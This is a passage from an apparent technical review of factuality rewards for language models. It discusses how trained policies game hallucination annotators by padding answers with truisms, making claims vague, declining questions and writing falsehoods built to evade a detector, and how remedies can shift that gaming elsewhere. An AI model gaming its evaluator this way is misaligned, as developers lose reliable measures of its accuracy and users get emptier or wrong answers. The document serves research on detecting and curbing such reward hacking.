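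| Errors in 40% of No Fact sentences at both checkpoints | 46.4% | 62.9% | 16.5 |
| Also errors in 10% of No Hallucination sentences at both | 41.8% | 56.6% | 14.8 |
| Errors in 10% of No Hallucination sentences before and 20% after | 41.8% | 50.3% | 8.5 |

The gain changes very little if the error rate stays the same, but shrinks a lot if the rate doubles. Someone who found the 20% error rate after training but never checked the original answers would have compared 50.3% with 47.4% and seen a gain of 2.9 points, when the real gain was 8.5. A developer who checked only the original answers and assumed that the error rate hadn't changed would have overestimated the gain.

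Even without gaming, an evaluator's error rate on one model's output is a poor guide to its error rate on another's. Godbole and Jia used human labels for one system to correct an evaluator's results for five others. The standard correction, based on how often the evaluator passes supported and unsupported claims, made the estimates worse on three of four datasets. On news summaries, the average error in the estimated hallucination rate rose from 3.9 to 15.3 points. Adjusting the evaluator's cut-off score helped on all four datasets, but this is impossible with an annotator that returns only a label. Godbole and Jia advise checking the evaluator on claims from both systems before concluding that one hallucinates less than the other.

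Some of the flagged sentences should be checked too. Suppose 35% of them are correct at both checkpoints, and 10% of the No Hallucination sentences are wrong. The share of correct sentences would then rise from 59.8% to 65.0%, a gain of only 5.2 points, while their number would fall from 580 to 434. Much of the apparent reduction in errors would be a loss of correct material.

### How many sentences to check

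The number of checks depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect. If people check $n$ sentences from each checkpoint and find error rates of $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between the rates has a 95% margin of about

$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

If two checkpoints have rates of 10% and 20%, checking 100 sentences from each gives a margin of error of 9.8 points, just under the 10-point difference between them. Checking 400 from each reduces the margin to 4.9 points. At five minutes a sentence, those 800 checks would take one person about 67 hours.

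Not every label needs so many checks. If people had checked 100 of the later No Fact sentences and found errors in 40%, the margin of error would be 9.6 points, but the final score would vary only between about 61% and 65%. The same margin for No Hallucination sentences would move the score by about six points either way, because there are nearly twice as many of them. Most of the checks should therefore go to the No Hallucination sentences.

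The formula assumes that the sentences are independent, but sentences from one answer often share a mistake, so it is better to take at most one from each answer. Checkers should see the question, the neighbouring sentences and evidence from more than one source, but not the annotator's label or the name of the checkpoint. If the sample contains equal numbers of each label, the developer has to weight the results by how common each label is. More checks reduce only sampling error, so they don't help if people disagree about what counts as support.

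### Human checks of trained models

Few studies have compared automatic scores with human judgement of models after factuality tuning. Amatya and colleagues took 300 claims, 50 from each of their five trained models and 50 from the untrained one. Two of the researchers labelled the claims separately, without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and agreed with each other on 78% of those that both could label. On the claims where they agreed, VeriScore gave the same verdict 84% of the time. They agreed with 97% of its acceptances but only 65% of its rejections.

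The 97% is evidence that VeriScore doesn't let many false claims through. The 65% suggests that it rejects many well-supported claims, so the 35% error rate in the example above is realistic for at least one evaluator. But only one of the five models had trained on a VeriScore reward, and its average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718, so it had hardly begun to exploit the evaluator, if it could at all. The published agreement figures also combine all six models, so they don't show whether VeriScore made different mistakes on the trained ones.

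In their F-DPO experiments, Chaduvula and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with human annotations on a sample of answers and found a correlation of 0.8. This shows that the judge could broadly distinguish better answers from worse ones. But the correlation can stay high even if the judge gives every answer from the trained model two extra points, which would inflate the measured gain. Calculating the average difference between judge and human scores separately for each model would reveal this bias.

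For comparison, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) tested its automatic raters on questions about images, using models that had not trained against them. The raters' scores for how many essential facts an answer covered had a rank correlation of 0.64 with human judgements. The tasks and measures differ too much to say whether training against a rater raises or lowers its agreement with people. No published study seems to have compared one annotator with blind human labels before and after a long training run on its verdicts, which would settle the question.

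### Reward and accuracy over the course of training

The other checks compare two checkpoints, but a plot of reward and accuracy at many checkpoints can show when a problem began. A different evaluator should measure the accuracy, using questions outside the training data. If both reward and accuracy rise, the policy is probably improving, but if reward keeps rising while accuracy levels off or falls, the policy may have started to exploit the annotator.

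*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a case in which the reward rose for 1,302 training steps while accuracy fell. The book covers rewards that a program can check, such as exact answers, so this can happen without a language model as judge. Verma recommends looking first at each component of the reward and how the model's behaviour has changed.

With too few questions, the accuracy curve could rise or fall sharply by chance. In another of Verma's experiments, a test on 36 examples ranked models differently from a test on 500. At 50% accuracy, the margin of error is about 16 points with 36 questions and about 4 with 500.

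Curves of simple behaviour are often easier to read than accuracy. When Amatya and colleagues ran KnowRL's reinforcement learning without its usual preliminary fine-tuning, the share of questions the model declined grew as follows:

| Fifth of the training run | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions declined | 7.2% | 14.2% | 33.7% | 93.1% | 96.8% |

The correctness part of the reward gives the model an incentive to decline questions. An attempt with a probability $p$ of being correct earns $2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$ points on average, and declining earns 1, so declining scores higher whenever $p$ is below two-thirds. By the middle of the run the model was declining a third of the questions, and a developer tracking that share could have stopped the run there. With the preliminary fine-tuning and the learning rate given in the KnowRL paper, the share stayed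 near 0.2%, so the reward alone didn't determine the outcome.

A gap between reward and accuracy can be a sign of reward hacking but doesn't prove it, because accuracy can also fall when the policy has forgotten something or adopted a format the test handles badly. If the developer uses the accuracy curve to choose the best checkpoint, they need to test that checkpoint on a fresh set of questions for the final result, because its lead may be partly due to chance.

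The curves can also rise together while the policy's answers contain fewer and fewer claims, so the plot should include the number of correct claims per answer.

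## Which changes to the reward reduce gaming, and what do they cost?

A developer who finds a policy gaming its annotator can change how the verdicts become a reward, or can retrain the annotator. The Meta team changed the reward by adding a bonus for relevance, and Kang and colleagues did so by using conservative reward models. Other researchers have removed partial credit, given some claims more weight, reordered preference pairs and trained an annotator against a model whose task is to fool it.

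### No credit for partly correct answers

Chen and colleagues' binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if the verifier detects no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved passages, and 0 otherwise.

When the reward is the share of claims that are correct, a policy can reduce the penalty for an error by adding easy claims. One wrong claim lowers the reward by ten points in an answer with ten claims, but by only 2.5 points in an answer with forty. Under the binary rule, one wrong claim removes the whole reward in both answers.

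The rule also suits GRPO in that it usually gives answers of about equal quality the same score, which leaves GRPO no trivial differences to magnify.

A single wrong verdict matters more with a binary reward. If a group contains eight accurate answers and the verifier wrongly fails one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The reward also stays at zero when the policy reduces the errors in an answer from five to one. If each answer has a 5% chance of being free of contradictions, all eight answers in a group score zero 66% of the time, and the group provides no training signal. Chen and colleagues didn't use the binary reward to build preference pairs for DPO, because so many prompts would have yielded no usable pair.

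This rule doesn't penalize undocumented inventions, so a policy could use them to replace errors that the passages contradict. There is no evidence of this happening on a large scale in the biographies. The test counted every unsupported claim as wrong, and these fell from about 21 to 5 per biography. Some of the remaining five may be undocumented inventions, but the published counts don't separate them from contradicted claims.

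An admission of ignorance receives the same reward as a correct answer, so only the KL penalty encourages the policy to attempt questions. It does so by favouring the starting model's ratio of correct answers to refusals. The method also needs a starting model that sometimes says "I don't know", since training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, on PopQA and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

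| Share of questions | PopQA, before | PopQA, after | GPQA, before | GPQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20.4% | 18.0% | 48.8% | 44.2% |
| Wrong | 71.2% | 26.8% | 50.0% | 28.3% |
| Declined | 8.4% | 55.2% | 1.2% | 27.5% |

The policy lost one correct answer for about every 18 wrong ones it avoided on PopQA, and one for about every five on GPQA.

### How the binary rule compares with VeriScore and a plain judge

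Chen and colleagues trained the same model with several other methods. Fine-tuning and DPO used answers that VeriScore had ranked. Two runs used GRPO, one with the VeriScore ratio as its reward and the other with a language model's rating of overall quality from 0 to 10. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how much a judge likes the answers to general requests. The last column averages those two and eight other tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

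| Qwen3-8B | Hallucination, long answers | Hallucination, short answers | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 | 61.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 17.4 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.3 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, plain judge | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 | 59.6 |
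| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 | 62.2 |

Training on the plain judge's ratings made long answers less accurate. In one printed example, correcting a factual error raised the rating by only 0.1 points, so a policy trained on these ratings earns little extra reward for getting facts right.

Using VeriScore as the reward reduced hallucination in long answers almost as much as the binary reward did, but the AlpacaEval score fell by 12.5 points. Chen and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the model added correct but irrelevant facts and wrote general statements that are trivially true. They give a pair of answers as an example but don't count how often either behavior occurred, so the main evidence is the drop in the quality scores. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the AlpacaEval score fell by only 3.3 points with VeriScore and rose by 1.3 with the binary reward.

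The accuracy comparison is more convincing than most because the policy trained with the binary reward scored better on the long-answer test, even though any circularity in that test favours VeriScore. The test extracted and verified claims with the same prompts as the VeriScore reward, but ran them on different models.

The comparison of side effects is less fair. Chen and colleagues planned to stop a run once a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general benchmark, but the VeriScore model they reported had lost 23% on AlpacaEval. An earlier checkpoint might have lost less, but also gained less accuracy. Their VeriScore reward also appears to lack the relevance term that restored the win rate in the Meta experiments, so the result shows only that the binary rule beats a plain ratio, not that it beats one with a relevance term.

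Two more runs suggest that a better verifier procedure matters as well as the binary score. In one, VeriScore was converted to a pass or fail at a threshold of 0.5, and answer quality still suffered. At that threshold, an answer with four correct claims out of ten can pass by adding two obviously true ones, so a threshold of 1 would have been a closer comparison with the binary reward. In the other run, the binary reward's own verifier gave a rating from 0 to 10 instead of a verdict, and the policy exploited the verifier's bias toward certain styles.

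The binary rule also takes less compute. The verifier reads the whole answer once instead of checking each claim, which made training two to four times as fast as with VeriScore. The main risk is that the policy says too little. In an ablation, a KL coefficient of 0.001 led to brief, uninformative answers, and 0.003 prevented this. Yet the main run on the 8B model used 0.001, while the 4B run used 0.003. The safe setting therefore seems to depend on the model, and a developer would have to find it by trial.

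### Weighting claims and delaying the penalty

A medical model needs to give detailed advice, so its developers can't accept a reward that makes it say less. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes a model whose task reward $R_{\text{task}}$ measures how many criteria for a good medical answer a judge considers met. It ranges from 0 to 1. A separate system splits the answer into claims, searches medical sources and labels each claim Supported, Refuted or Uncertain. The obvious way to combine the two is

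$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{hallucinated}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

The developers name two forms of reward hacking that this penalty can encourage. In "redundancy-induced dilution", the model adds correct statements of little value to increase $N_{\text{total}}$. In "penalty-induced conservatism", it shortens its answers to avoid the penalty and stops exploring more complex reasoning.

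To prevent dilution, they group claims with similar meanings, keep one claim $c_k$ from each group, and give it a weight:

$$w(c_k) = \max_j \cos(\mathcal{E}_{c_k}, \mathcal{E}_{s_j}), \qquad R_{\text{fact}} = -\,\frac{\sum_k w(c_k)\, b_k}{\sum_k w(c_k) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ turns a text into a vector that represents its meaning, $s_j$ is a sentence in the answer, and $b_k$ is 1 if the claim is Refuted or Uncertain and 0 if it is Supported. The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The weight is the claim's similarity to the sentence it most resembles. The developers intend it to make errors in central diagnostic statements count more than errors in marginal ones.

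The formula doesn't quite do this. Every claim comes from a sentence in the answer, so its weight mostly reflects how much of that sentence it covers. A truism that takes up a whole sentence therefore gets more weight than a wrong dose in the middle of a long one. The table uses invented weights to illustrate how the two penalties compare on an answer with four claims, one of them wrong.

| Answer | Penalty by count | Penalty by weight |
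|---|---|---|
| Four claims, each with weight 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Four paraphrases of correct claims added | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Four different truisms added, each with weight 0.95 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Wrong claim moved into a longer sentence, weight 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Grouping stops a policy from diluting an error with paraphrases, but the policy can still dilute it with new truisms. The weights also give the policy an incentive to put its errors in long sentences.

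To prevent conservatism, the developers apply the penalty in full only when the answer already does well on the task:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, R_{\text{fact}}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\!\left(10 \cdot \frac{R_{\text{task}} - 0.85}{0.20}\right)$$

The factor $\lambda$ is near 0 for task rewards below 0.75 and near 1 for those above 0.95. The model can therefore learn to give complete answers before the penalty for errors takes effect.

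As a side effect of the gate, an answer that does better on the task can also receive a larger penalty. The next table gives the total reward for an answer with few errors and for one with many.

| Task reward | $\lambda$ | Total if $R_{\text{fact}} = -0.05$ | Total if $R_{\text{fact}} = -0.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
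| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

If the model can't remove the errors in the last column, it earns more for a mediocre answer than for one that meets every criterion. Smaller penalties can also discourage progress, because around the middle of the range, doing slightly better on the task lowers the total reward whenever the factuality penalty exceeds 0.08. In the developers' test, 8.3% of claims were Refuted or Uncertain before factuality training, so an average answer was close to that threshold. The small change in task performance suggests that the model didn't exploit the gate much, if at all.

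### What the Baichuan reward achieved

The main results come from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, and from the developers' own count of errors in the answers.

| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3 without the factuality reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| M3 with the factuality reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High, for comparison | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

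Errors fell by nearly half, but the HealthBench score also fell by 1.1 points. In a separate ablation, *Baichuan-M3* compares three rewards, starting training from the same intermediate checkpoint each time. The task reward alone raised the HealthBench score to about 0.68 and the hallucination rate to about 0.08. Adding the fixed penalty reduced hallucination but severely damaged task performance. The full method lowered the hallucination rate to about 0.035 and kept the HealthBench score at about 0.665.

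This supports the combination but doesn't show which part works, because no run used the weights or the gate alone. The comparison also includes only one fixed penalty, and a smaller one might have done less damage.

A more serious weakness of the error count is that it divides errors by the total number of claims, without grouping or weighting them, so a model could lower it by the same dilution that the developers set out to prevent. They don't report how many claims the answers contained. The test also uses an improved version of the training system, with GPT-5 extracting the claims and live searches replacing stored verdicts. It would catch mistakes from the cheaper parts of the training system, but probably not those from the procedure that both systems share.

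Those cheaper components can miss errors. The 8-billion-parameter extractor used in training found only 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, and errors in any kind of claim it regularly misses go unpenalized. To save searches, the system also reuses an earlier verdict when a new claim has a similar meaning. The developers acknowledge that it may treat two claims with slightly different doses as the same. They rely on grouping and weighting claims to reduce this problem, but grouping also depends on similar meaning, so it could merge a correct dose with a wrong one.

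Another result suggests a real change in behaviour. The developers probed the model's apparent knowledge about each claim it made. After factuality training, the share of refuted claims that matched the model's own mistaken beliefs rose to 44.9%, so the training seems to have removed mainly errors that the model had the knowledge to avoid.

### Correcting the order of preference pairs

Gaming can begin with the training data if annotators prefer a fluent false answer to a plain true one. F-DPO, the method of Chaduvula and colleagues, tries to correct such pairs before DPO begins. GPT-4o-mini labels each answer $h = 0$ if it judges it factual and $h = 1$ if it finds a hallucination. If only the preferred answer is labelled $h = 1$, the method swaps the two. For example, if annotators preferred a confident answer that names Sydney as the capital of Australia to a short one that names Canberra,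 the swap makes training favour the Canberra answer.

The method then adds a margin $\lambda$ to every pair in which the labels differ:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y_w) - d(y_l) - \lambda\,(h_l - h_w)\,]\big)\big]$$

If the labels are equal, F-DPO is the same as ordinary DPO. If they differ, the policy has to separate the two answers much further before the loss becomes small. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and the recommended margin of 100, once $d(y_w) - d(y_l)$ reaches 20, ordinary DPO pushes the answers apart at about 12% of its maximum strength, whereas F-DPO still pushes at nearly full strength. The policy therefore follows the factuality labels more closely, including any that are wrong.

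On Qwen3-8B, swapping and the margin together cut the measured hallucination rate from 0.424 to 0.084. The rate was 0.302 with ordinary DPO, 0.280 with swapping alone and 0.150 with the margin alone, so most of the improvement came from the margin. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and judged the test answers. For the test, it used a milder judging prompt and scored each answer from 0 to 10, and a score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data.

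The fivefold drop may partly reflect improvements other than accuracy. On the same prompts, GPT-4o-mini rated 49.2% of the original model's answers as inadequately helpful, compared with 12.4% after F-DPO. Ordinary DPO, which had no factuality labels, also reduced both this share and the figure that fell fivefold. The original model's answers evidently had broad faults, and some of these may have affected the factuality score.

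On AlpacaEval, the same judge found hallucinations in only 1.7% of the original model's answers and 3.0% after F-DPO, or roughly 14 and 24 answers out of 805. A difference that small could be chance, but the large improvement clearly didn't carry over. In the main test, F-DPO lowered the hallucination rate of six of the seven models and raised Gemma-2-2B's from 0.098 to 0.116.

The best evidence of a real gain from F-DPO comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-14B, on a test that doesn't use GPT-4o-mini. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the model chose the single correct option 58.5% of the time after F-DPO, compared with 50.0% before training and 47.2% after ordinary DPO. Chaduvula and colleagues report no such result for Qwen3-8B, and they acknowledge that the judge and the trained model may miss the same errors. F-DPO needs only two labels per pair and one round of training,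 but it doesn't protect against a judge that is consistently wrong.

### Training the annotator against an adversary

None of these methods updates the annotator as the policy's writing changes. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, trained a detector, which is an annotator in the terms used here, against a generator that learns to write hallucinations it will miss. Both start from the same small language model, and the process repeats these steps:

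1. They train a first detector on answers in which people have marked the hallucinations.
2. The generator reads a question with its source passages and writes a plausible answer that departs from them. The detector checks each answer ten times.
3. GRPO trains the generator to write answers that the detector often misses.
4. The new generator writes hallucinated answers, the base model writes faithful ones, and the detector trains on both.

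If the detector catches an answer in a share $\hat{p}$ of the ten checks, the generator earns

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat{p} = 0 \\ 1 - \hat{p} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An answer that the detector never catches in ten checks gets no reward, because it may not contain a hallucination. This rule also keeps many of the falsehoods that the detector misses most often out of its training data. If the detector has a 5% chance of catching a certain kind of falsehood on each check, about 60% of such answers pass all ten checks and are left out. A policy trained for factuality could exploit these consistent errors.

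The synthetic hallucination labels are correct only if every generated answer that passes the filters is a hallucination. An answer passes if it lacks the known correct answer, or if it names a person, place or other entity that appears in neither the question nor the passages. A faithful answer might also pass, for example by using an unfamiliar form of a name. Yang and colleagues read ten of the accepted answers and found hallucinations in nine, but with so small a sample the true share could be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%. The labels on the faithful examples similarly depend on the base model following the passages when told to and giving an answer that contains the correct one.

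Without the filters, the generator wrote faithful answers and still received the full reward for fooling the detector. None of the ten answers checked by hand contained a hallucination. The reported average reward was 1.0, but the formula allows at most 0.9 with ten checks, so the ablation probably also dropped the rule about undetected answers. The filters may therefore matter less than the ablation suggests.

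The generator then got around the filters by refusing questions or writing trivial and evasive answers, which contained neither the correct answer nor a real falsehood. Yang and colleagues had to add a penalty for these responses. This is some of the most direct evidence that a model under pressure to avoid detection will produce empty sentences. But the penalty also removes those sentences from the training data, so the detector is not trained to recognise them.

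Over three rounds, the detector's F1 score (which combines the share of hallucinations caught with the share of flags that are correct) rose from 70.1 to 74.3 on RAGTruth, a collection of answers with human-marked hallucinations. GPT-4o scored 74.5. The gain came from catching more hallucinations, 72.4% instead of 63.1%, while the share of flags that were correct fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. Used as a reward, the final detector would miss fewer falsehoods but penalise slightly more true statements.

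A control run by Yang and colleagues shows that adapting the generator helps the detector. They kept the generator fixed and gave another detector the same amount of training. Its score on LLM-AggreFact, which combines eleven fact-checking datasets, rose from 82.5 to 83.3 in the first round and then fell to 73.6. With an adapting generator, the score rose to 83.8 and then 84.4. This supports refreshing an annotator's examples instead of training it repeatedly on old ones.

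The only model that Yang and colleagues trained on the detector's verdicts was the generator, whose task was to deceive it. They never used the detector to train a policy to be factual, so we don't know whether the improved detector would resist gaming by such a policy. To adapt the method, a developer would need to add the policy's own recent answers to the detector's training data, with human labels for the sentences the detector consistently passes. This would bring back much of the human labour that automatic annotators are meant to save.

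### When a remedy moves the bias elsewhere

A remedy can remove the fault it targets and leave almost as much gaming as before. Suppose a model can answer a question plainly, pad its answer with obvious truths or make its claims too vague to check. The annotator gives these answers rewards of 0.60, 0.90 and 0.85. The developer then corrects the reward for padding to 0.60. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula for the best policy with a KL penalty gives these shares:

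| Kind of answer | Starting model | Trained on the original reward | Trained after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 60% | 9% | 19% |
| Padded | 20% | 57% | 6% |
| Vague | 20% | 35% | 75% |

The correction cut the share of padded answers from 57% to 6%, but the share that were either padded or vague fell only from 91% to 81%. Vague answers were still rewarded, and most of the probability that padding lost went to them. A developer who counted only padded answers would miss this shift and conclude that the correction had worked.

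This has happened in real training. The insurance model began mixing languages after its developers penalised copying, and Yang and colleagues' generator began giving evasive answers after they filtered out faithful ones. Both teams noticed because the new behaviour was conspicuous. A developer who measured only the original fault could easily miss a subtler change, such as a shift towards claims that are slightly harder to check.

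In *Baichuan-M3*, an automated agent proposes new criteria for the task reward when the model learns to exploit the existing ones, and medical experts check that the new criteria won't simply shift the hacking elsewhere. However, the system retires a criterion once the model stops violating it, after which nothing in the reward discourages the model from violating it again.

To rule out such a shift, a developer would need to measure the total gap between the annotator's verdicts and the truth, not just the feature that the remedy targets. This requires training two policies a similar distance from the same starting model, one with the remedy and one without. Human checkers would label a random sample of sentences from each policy as true and useful, false, or empty, without knowing which policy wrote them. They should also be free to report faults not listed in advance.

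Suppose the annotator passes 85% of the sentences from both policies. If people accept 60% of the sentences from the policy trained without the remedy and 61% from the policy trained with it, the remedy has probably shifted the bias rather than removed it. If they accept 60% and 80%, the remedy has removed most of the bias. The developer should repeat the comparison later in training, because a policy may take time to learn another way to game the reward. No one seems to have published this comparison for Binary RAR, the Baichuan reward, F-DPO or a detector trained by self-play.
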